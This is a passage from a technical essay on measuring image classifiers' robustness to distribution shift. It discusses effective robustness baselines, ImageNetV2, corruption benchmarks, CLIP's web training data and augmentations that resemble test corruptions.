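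Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report the capabilities correlation, that they look for safety properties that don't correlate with capability, and that developers not claim improved safety unless they have improved it by more than general progress would. The first and third recommendations are norms, so they are open to the objection that Ren and colleagues raise against Relative mCE. Reporting a correlation is at least easier, because a benchmark's designers can do it once, in the paper that introduces it, while a controlled metric depends on everyone who later uses the test.

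## Does clean accuracy predict accuracy under shift well enough to subtract it?

Effective robustness compares a model with a line fitted to other models, so the score can only be as reliable as the line. The first strong evidence for such a line came from an experiment on overfitting to test sets. Researchers had tuned their models on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, so some of the apparent progress might have applied only to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets from the same image sources, following the original labelling instructions. The new ImageNet set is called ImageNetV2.

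Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both ImageNet sets and AlexNet 64th on both. On ImageNet, a simple formula gives the new accuracy:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%.$$

For ResNet-152, which gets 78.3% on the old pictures, the formula predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the true figure is 67.0%.

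Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.11 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. If tuning on the test images had caused the drop, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. These slopes also count against subtracting clean accuracy, which assumes a slope of 1. On CIFAR-10, an old convolutional network with 88.5% accuracy lost 11.0 points, while the best model, with 98.4%, lost only 2.9. Judged by the size of the drop, the best model looks almost four times as robust, but both models are within two points of the fitted line.

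The size of the drop depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose the pictures. They asked online workers to pick the candidate pictures that belonged to a given class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when the researchers kept the pictures workers picked most often, but 11.8 points lower when they kept pictures that workers picked at rates matching the originals. All these pictures had correct labels, and a straight line relating original accuracy to new accuracy fitted well each time, so a fitted baseline could account for the differences in difficulty.

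### How widely the line holds

*Accuracy on the Line* extended the search to more than 3,000 trained models. These included neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures. The paper measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
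|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a recreated test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
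| Tissue samples | A new hospital | 0.40 |

For natural shifts from ImageNet, Taori and colleagues' fits range from an $R^2$ of 1.00 down to 0.83.

The lines are straight only after a change of scale. *Accuracy on the Line* uses the probit, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Like the logit, it stretches the ends of the range. On ImageNetV2 it raises $R^2$ only from 0.98 to 1.0 after rounding, but the change matters for weak models. Recht and colleagues' formula, which uses raw percentages, predicts 18.8% on ImageNetV2 for a method from before deep learning that gets 24.1%. A researcher using that formula would give the method an effective robustness of more than five points.

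Where the trend is strong, ordinary changes to a model or its training rarely move it off the trend line. In the CIFAR-10.2 experiments, changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training on as little as 1% of the data moved models along the same line. Recht and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on their new images, and its result fell almost exactly on the line.

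### Why a line would appear

Recht and colleagues offer a toy explanation. Suppose every picture has a difficulty $\tau$ and every model $j$ a skill $s_j$, and the model labels the picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over pictures gives an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

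On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one is also a linear function of accuracy on the other.

For example, suppose $\sigma=1$ on both sets and the new pictures are harder by 0.5 on average. A model with 80% accuracy on the old set gets about 69% on the new one, and a model with 90% gets about 82%. The same change in difficulty lowers the weaker model's accuracy by 11 points and the stronger model's by 8, even though the two are equally robust.

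The explanation assumes that models differ in only one skill and that the same pictures are hard for all of them. A training method that helped with blurred pictures but not with sharp ones would add a second skill and move the model off the line, which is what effective robustness is supposed to detect. But if ordinary models already differ in several skills, they will scatter around the line even without any robustness technique.

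*Accuracy on the Line* has a different model, which explains more about when this happens. Each example is a point $x$ in $d$ dimensions with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The points with label $y$ follow a bell curve centred on $\mu y$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. Working out both accuracies gives

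$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The last term differs between classifiers, so it could move them off the line. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, and the paper proves that, with high probability, the term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Without that term, the equation describes a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

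The proof requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who chooses $\Delta$ after seeing $\theta$ can move classifiers off the line, and so can extra training data that contains information about the shift. The proof also requires the examples to vary equally in all directions, or at least the shift to preserve the pattern of their variation, which image noise often doesn't do.

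### Corruptions that break the line

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. *Accuracy on the Line* found strong linear trends between clean and corrupted accuracy for eight of them, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur, with $R^2$ of about 0.94 or more. It found no linear trend for several others, and Gaussian noise was among the worst fits.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the images vary a lot in broad patterns of light and dark and much less in fine detail. Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation to both. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the images, which records how much they vary in each direction, and let the noise have variance $s^2$. On the probit scale, a linear classifier's clean and noisy accuracies are then

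$$\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta+s^2\|\theta\|^2}}.$$

Noisy accuracy depends on $\|\theta\|^2$, the overall size of the weights, which can't be inferred from clean accuracy. For example, if two hypothetical classifiers both have 90% clean accuracy, $\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta=1$ and $s=1$, but $\|\theta\|^2$ is 0.5 for one and 4 for the other, their noisy accuracies are about 85% and 72%. Ridge regularisation, a standard way of keeping weights small, therefore improves robustness to noise in this model.

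*Accuracy on the Line* tested the explanation by replacing the original noise with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. Since this noise is strongest where the images already vary most, it should affect all classifiers similarly. For the same models, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is convincing evidence for such a simple theory, although the theory doesn't explain every weak trend.

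The paper also found that many of the corruptions follow a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. It doesn't explain why, so we can't assume that a baseline that works for corrupted ImageNet images will work for small images.

### Weak trends in the test data

A weak trend can also come from the test set. On the tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Training each model ten times and averaging the results left $R^2$ at 0.39, so random variation in training wasn't the main cause. But the dataset comes from only 50 slides, ten of them from the new hospital, and images cut from the same slide resemble each other.

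To test how much such resemblance matters, *Accuracy on the Line* built artificial test sets from varying numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures and many altered copies of each. The linear fit was very poor with only a handful of distinct pictures per class, but $R^2$ reached 0.94 with hundreds. A test set with thousands of images can therefore still have too few distinct pictures to show a trend.

The strength of the trend also depends on the clean test set. In an early version of the wildlife data, clean test pictures could come from the same burst of shots as training pictures. Models scored highly on these near-copies, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely. The trend was much weaker than in a later version that separated training and test pictures by date.

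### What a poor fit does to the score

The scatter of ordinary models around the line is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the spread of their shifted accuracies. Suppose that spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 10 points. (The conversion is rough, because researchers fit the lines on the probit or logit scale.)

| $R^2$ | Typical distance of an ordinary model from the line |
|---|---|
| 0.996 | 0.6 points |
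| 0.83 | 4.1 points |
| 0.44 | 7.5 points |

An effective robustness of +5 would be extraordinary in the top row. In the bottom row, about a quarter of ordinary models would score +5 or higher by luck or because of an unrelated feature of their design. On the tissue samples, two equally accurate models can differ by 45 points of effective robustness even if neither used a robustness technique.

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images better than it does under some shifts and worse than under others. A straight line fitted to the clean errors and mCEs of Hendrycks and Dietterich's eleven networks has an $R^2$ of about 0.84, and the networks typically lie about 6 mCE points from it, or nearly 5 percentage points of error. VGG-19 is 9 mCE points worse than the line and ResNeXt-101 is 6.5 points better, purely because of their architectures. Eleven networks are too few for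 a precise estimate, but a gain of two or three points over such a baseline is weak evidence that a robustness method works.

A baseline with the wrong shape causes systematic errors. For example, a single straight line through the bend in the ImageNet-A trend would make models near the bend look fragile and those at either end look robust. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem at the bend by using two lines, but *Accuracy on the Line* found that their baselines for ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and one of the video sets still predict poorly for low-accuracy models.

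Accuracy may be the wrong quantity to fit. If one class is much more common than the others, a model can score well by nearly always choosing it, and its accuracy under shift then depends largely on how common that class remains. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, notes that shifts often come with such imbalances, and therefore also looks for a trend in macro F1, which weights every class equally.

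### Trends that run the other way

Higher clean accuracy can also go with lower accuracy under shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each on the tissue samples, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For almost every network, the classifiers that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The range of clean accuracies was narrow, so the researchers also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These covered a wider range and showed the decline more clearly, although among weaker classifiers, accuracy on the new hospital rose with clean accuracy.

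Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models they chose. Researchers usually vary their models by testing many architectures, but different architectures often learn similar things. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical column, much like the one *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* had reported.

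They found inverse trends on four of five further datasets. One contains abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, for a language model to sort into 172 subject categories. Another, Waterbirds, pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background and reverses the pairing in the test pictures. We can't infer from these results how common inverse trends are, since the team was looking for them and Waterbirds practically guarantees one. But the results show that the slope of a baseline can depend on which models go into the fit. On CIFAR-10.2, further training moved a network up the common line, while on the tissue samples it could move a classifier towards higher clean accuracy and lower accuracy under shift.

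The trend can also be curved. Teney and colleagues describe work by Liang and colleagues on shifts that change the mix of subgroups in the data. In that work, the correlation is negative for some models and positive for others, with a turning point in between.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise in the data can be enough to break the linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy when the data also contains nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label. Its theory covers linear classifiers and gives three conditions that together suffice: the classifier puts substantial weight on nuisance features, the shift on average pushes those features against the weights, and many examples lie close enough to the decision boundary for the push to change the answer. A classifier could meet all three conditions and still have excellent clean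 accuracy.

### Benchmarks that may not test what they claim

A strong linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift makes the baseline reliable, but *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a sign that the benchmark may be misspecified.

Their argument concerns spurious correlations, patterns that help a model on its training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would do well on similar images but could miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

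Researchers often use tests under distribution shift to see whether models avoid such shortcuts. If the shift made shortcuts harmful, a model that exploited them would gain clean accuracy and lose shifted accuracy. Yet on many popular benchmarks the two rise together, and training without special techniques often gives the highest shifted accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the shifts in these benchmarks don't change the shortcuts enough to make them harmful, though one could also read the pattern as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

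Suppose, for example, that models can use two equally informative features, the lung itself and the tube. Each feature is centred on $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the diagnosis, with a standard deviation of 1. One model uses only the lung, and another adds the two features.

| What happens to the tube feature | Lung only | Lung and tube |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 84% | 92% |
| Half as informative | 84% | 86% |
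| Uninformative | 84% | 76% |
| Reversed | 84% | 50% |

The model that relies on the tube has the higher clean accuracy. If the tube is only half as informative at the new hospital, this model is still more accurate there, and a researcher comparing many such models would find that accuracy under shift rises with clean accuracy. Higher clean accuracy would then seem to bring robustness, although the model would fail badly wherever the tube stopped being a useful clue. The trend reverses only when the tube loses more than about 59% of its signal. This agrees with the condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that the shift must reverse the non-causal correlation or weaken it sufficiently relative to the noise.

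Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They also examine leading datasets, including some from the widely used DomainBed and WILDS collections. Most still show accuracy on the line, so by this standard they are misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious features. According to Stanford HAI, the team recommends choosing benchmarks without this pattern and being wary of averages across datasets. To build better benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations in the data.

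The argument is sound for benchmarks meant to test reliance on shortcuts, but it doesn't apply directly to ImageNet-C, which tests performance on corrupted pictures whatever the reason for it. The two kinds of benchmark may still overlap. If a network relies on fine texture that is informative in clean pictures, noise can hide that texture while leaving the larger shapes visible. This would be a case of a feature losing its signal relative to the noise, and Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions that disrupt the linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy on CIFAR-10.

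Choosing benchmarks because they lack a strong positive linear trend is also risky, since the trend may be missing because the test set has too few distinct examples, not because it is a good test of shortcuts. The tissue samples show both a weak overall trend and signs of a real trade-off, so a benchmark designer can't tell from a low $R^2$ alone which explanation is right.

A strong linear trend can also hide failures within one test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method called OODSelect to find groups of test examples on which more accurate models do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. The overall trend can still rise. For example, if better models gain 10 points on half of the examples and lose 4 on the other half, they gain 3 on average.

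This kind of search is designed to find examples that break the trend, so it is unsurprising that it found some. The result is more worrying because the examples in each group had recognisable content in common, and because some groups were so large. Corruption scores also average over many conditions, so the trend can fit the average well without fitting each corruption well.

### Strong lines leave little to measure

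Controlled metrics therefore have a well-defined expected accuracy to subtract only when clean accuracy and accuracy under shift follow a strong linear trend, and ordinary models then hardly differ from that expectation. Models differ a great deal when the trend is weak, but nobody can say with confidence what accuracy to expect.

ImageNetV2 is the clearest case in which clean accuracy closely predicts accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the Line* conjectures that every model trained normally on ImageNet alone has an ImageNetV2 accuracy within one percentage point of a fixed curve. If so, effective robustness can't exceed one point for any of them. Recht and colleagues estimate that using only 10,000 pictures also gives a 95% margin of error of up to about one point. Some of that error cancels when models are tested on the same pictures, but a half-point difference between two models would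 still mean little.

Dünkel and colleagues found that larger image classifiers in the DeiT3 family lost less accuracy on images generated by the researchers. To see whether size itself helped, they calculated the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, which removes the part of the relationship that clean accuracy explains. It was −0.358, so the larger models' advantage came from their higher clean accuracy, and extra parameters brought no further benefit.

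*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses the same technique, partial correlation, to test whether language models that do well on one shifted test also do well on others after controlling for performance on familiar data. But the usual version assumes a straight-line relationship, so if the relationship is curved or the data mix several trends, some of the effect of clean accuracy can remain in the result.

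Ordinary models can follow a trend closely even if unusual models depart from it, which makes the dilemma less severe. This seems to be the case for ImageNet corruptions. Ordinary architectures scatter by roughly 5 percentage points around the rough ImageNet-C line above, while Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 14.2 points for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Their average covers more corruptions, so the comparison is loose, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an artifact of the baseline.

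## Comparing models trained on different data

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy under distribution shift with that of other models with the same clean accuracy, usually measured on ImageNet. This works for models trained on ImageNet, because the test pictures resemble their training pictures. Many newer models are trained instead on captioned pictures from the web. ImageNet differs slightly from their training data, so their accuracy on it may understate how well they do on familiar pictures. The baseline for their accuracy under distribution shift is then too low, and they look robust when they exceed it.

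### CLIP and the ImageNet line

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, made this a practical problem. CLIP learns to match pictures with text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with one short caption per class, such as "a photo of a toucan", and picks the best match. It can therefore work "zero-shot", without training on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts from Taori and colleagues' study. They reported plain accuracy on each shift but based their main comparison on effective robustness. They plotted average accuracy under shift against ImageNet accuracy, with lines fitted on the logit scale. Every zero-shot CLIP model was far above the line for ImageNet models. They also said that zero-shot CLIP shrinks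 the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%, which is a claim about raw drops. Their robustness section mentions ImageNet-C only as an example of a synthetic shift and reports no mCE.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 60.2% | 88.9% |
| CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 66.2% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
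| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 47.6% | 74.7% |

Zero-shot CLIP beat the best earlier results on five of the seven shifts, so its success doesn't depend on controlling for clean accuracy. But some of its lead came from being able to use each test's own class names, which has little to do with handling unusual pictures. One of the video sets has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks, so testers have to combine an ImageNet model's predictions for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Giving CLIP each test's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few datasets.

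The middle row of the table comes from training a simple classifier on top of CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. ImageNetV2 was the exception, and there the direct and controlled metrics disagree completely. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give this line for ordinary models:

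$$\text{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{V2}})=0.9225\cdot\text{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})-0.4896.$$

For zero-shot CLIP, the baseline predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2. CLIP scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is +5.9 points. For the adapted version, the baseline predicts 75.8% and the actual accuracy is 75.9%. Training on ImageNet therefore raised CLIP's ImageNetV2 accuracy by 5.8 points but reduced its effective robustness to 0.1 points.

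### What happens during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues took networks that had learned from other collections, including a Google collection of 300 million images, and trained them further on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. They tracked effective robustness from one pass through the training data to the next, and found that it rose until partway through training and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

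The networks kept getting more accurate on both the clean and the shifted test. Their effective robustness declined only because the accuracy predicted by the line rose faster than their actual accuracy on the shifted test. Someone choosing a model for pictures like those in ImageNetV2 would therefore want the fully trained one. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which scores models directly on unfamiliar image styles, also found that full fine-tuning gave the best results (73% on average) and training only a final classifier gave the worst (61%).

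The mid-training peak seems to reflect a real difference in what the networks can recognise. Ordinary models largely agree on which pictures are hard, and all of those in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures. The best of the effectively robust networks got 237 of these right, about a tenth, spread over 198 classes. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. They also tried to keep the advantage to the end of training, for example by mixing in pictures from the original collection so that the network wouldn't forget them. The network forgot less, but its effective robustness still disappeared.

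### Language or data?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the training objective, which trains a network to distinguish matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones.

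To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks on the pictures with this text and others on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same trend, far below CLIP's. These networks were weak (the best caption-trained one got 31.5% on ImageNet), so the test is better evidence about the trend than about what captions might do for a strong model.

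They also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-like data but removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on only the images in YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. CLIP trained on the same set reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

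The other candidate explanations also failed. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. Changing the test captions sometimes raised it, but only by making the model less accurate, and Fang and colleagues produced the same rise by mixing in random answers. They ruled out the number of images using earlier evidence that training on a random part of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged. That left the source of the images as the main cause.

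Andreassen and colleagues' results fit this conclusion. One of their networks was trained on Google's labelled images, without captions. They tested it without any ImageNet training by mapping Google's classes to ImageNet's. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 matched CLIP's, and its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

### Two clean test sets

If the training images determine effective robustness, a model's advantage might come from the choice of clean test. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the clean test was made from YFCC images. The models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same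 in both comparisons.

An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Clean test A | Clean test B | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on data like A | 80% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Model trained on data like B | 70% | 80% | 66.7% |

Suppose two models trained on different data both score 66.7% under distribution shift. On clean test A, which matches the first model's training data, the first model scores 80% and the second 70%. On clean test B, which matches the second model's training data, the scores are reversed. If the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right, 80% clean accuracy predicts 66.7% under shift and 70% predicts 53.8%. Using test A, the first model has zero effective robustness and the second has +12.8 points. Using test B, the results are reversed. Each model looks more robust on the test that matches the other's training data because its clean accuracy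 is lower there.

Shi and colleagues therefore control for both clean accuracies at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two clean tests, the expected accuracy under shift is

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b.$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. In the invented example, a plane with equal weights predicts the same value for both models, and the difference disappears.

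Fitting the plane takes many models with different combinations of $x$ and $y$. Shi and colleagues trained networks on each dataset, on random subsets of each, and on mixtures in various proportions. Web collections have no class labels, so the team made clean tests by matching captions with ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced set of pictures. They found the largest effect when comparing ImageNet with 15 million captioned images from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. They used 107 models, of which 37 were trained on ImageNet, 14 were CLIP models trained on LAION, and 56 were trained on mixtures.

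| Shifted test | $R^2$, one clean test | $R^2$, two clean tests | LAION models' effective robustness, one clean test | Two clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| Sketches | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

The LAION models' average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. The ImageNet models had started at −5.05 because the line was fitted to all the models together, so the difference between the two groups shrank from 11 points to almost zero. The YFCC models' average fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

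Adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit on the data used to fit it, but a rise in $R^2$ from 0.216 to 0.982 over 107 models is far too large to be explained by that. The plane also worked fairly well for models that were not used in the fit. The average for CLIP models from the open-source OpenCLIP project, trained on LAION, fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. That average still includes +7.5 on ImageNet-R, partly offset by small negative scores on sketches and ObjectNet.

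Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. This seems right for ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs. It is more debatable for sketches, because LAION contains many drawings. Accuracy on a LAION test therefore partly measures how well a model recognises drawings, so controlling for it removes some of the ability that the sketch test was meant to detect. The plane shows that CLIP's success on sketches is what one would expect from its training data, but CLIP is still useful to people who need a model that can recognise sketches.

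### Drawings in the training data

Researchers can also change the training data and measure the effect on the model. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first tested whether near-copies of test pictures explained CLIP's robustness. For each picture in the sketch test, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet, which took out 8.3 million of 201 million images. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but this was still about 30 points above what the ImageNet line predicts, so near-copies couldn't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

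The filter removed sketches of a dog if the test had a similar sketch of a dog, but it left plenty of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of a set filtered against six tests at once still consisted of drawings, paintings and other renditions. They trained a program to separate these from photographs and put together 57 million LAION images that were almost all photographs. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of the same size and tested it on cleaned-up versions of the usual benchmarks:

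| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Most of CLIP's skill with drawings came from training on drawings. The model trained only on photographs matched the LAION model's effective robustness on natural photographs but had far less on renditions. Both results use the ImageNet line, so Shi and colleagues' objection applies to the result on natural photographs.

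Radford and colleagues had seen a hint of this. CLIP's accuracy was only 88% on a standard set of handwritten digits, worse than that of a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no pictures resembling those digits.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Corruption benchmarks have the same weakness, even when every model trains on ImageNet. Researchers routinely use augmentation, altering training pictures to make a network more robust, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls it a dominant direction in the field. ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on the test corruptions, but an augmentation can obey the rules and still closely imitate one of them. For example, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur.

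Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance. They describe each alteration by how much, on average, it changes a trained network's internal description of a picture. If $f(a)$ is that change for one sampled augmentation $a$, and $\bar f_c$ is the average change for a corruption $c$, the distance between an augmentation scheme and the corruption is

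$$d=\min_{a}\|f(a)-\bar f_c\|.$$

The formula uses the closest sample, not the average one, because a few similar pictures in the training data are enough. In one experiment, the error on pictures with impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had that noise.

Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training augmentations to the corruption was above 0.6, so networks trained on closer augmentations tended to make fewer mistakes. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

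They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. The ten include bright sparkles and a checkerboard of blanked-out squares. They set the severities so that both benchmarks would be about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
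|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions it keeps only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. Five other models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new benchmark isn't simply harder. The results still depend on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be barely better than standard training.

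Direct metrics such as mCE count all of these gains as progress. Controlled metrics don't help much, because training on imitations of a corruption barely changes clean accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' tests, combining DeepAugment and AugMix left ResNet-50's clean accuracy almost unchanged, so subtracting clean accuracy can't remove the 7.7 points that failed to carry over. The controlled score can even make the gain look more like real robustness than it is, since general accuracy doesn't explain it.

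Mintun and colleagues recommend treating an augmentation that resembles a test corruption with the same care as one that is identical to it, and keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the main 15 for this. Some studies find that corruption robustness carries over to natural photographs and others don't, perhaps because it carries over only when the photographs look like the synthetic corruptions.

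### Corruptions that the web has already supplied

Web training data already contains noisy, blurred and compressed pictures, so nobody has to add them through designed augmentation. Li and colleagues give further evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer new to web-trained models. They simplified it to 16 broad classes and found that recent models had levelled off at high scores, while accuracies on their own benchmark, LAION-C, still varied widely. LAION-C could be harder without being less familiar to the models, so their searches of the training data matter more.

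LAION-C's six distortions interfere with cues a classifier might rely on. One turns the picture into a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The other four break it into bent vertical lines, shift and recolour horizontal strips, overlay geometric shapes, or brighten and darken alternate squares of a grid. The five intensities range from one at which performance is nearly perfect to one at which either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess.

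Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information. They took a large CLIP model and trained it on the six distortions:

| Distortion | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
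| Light and dark grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

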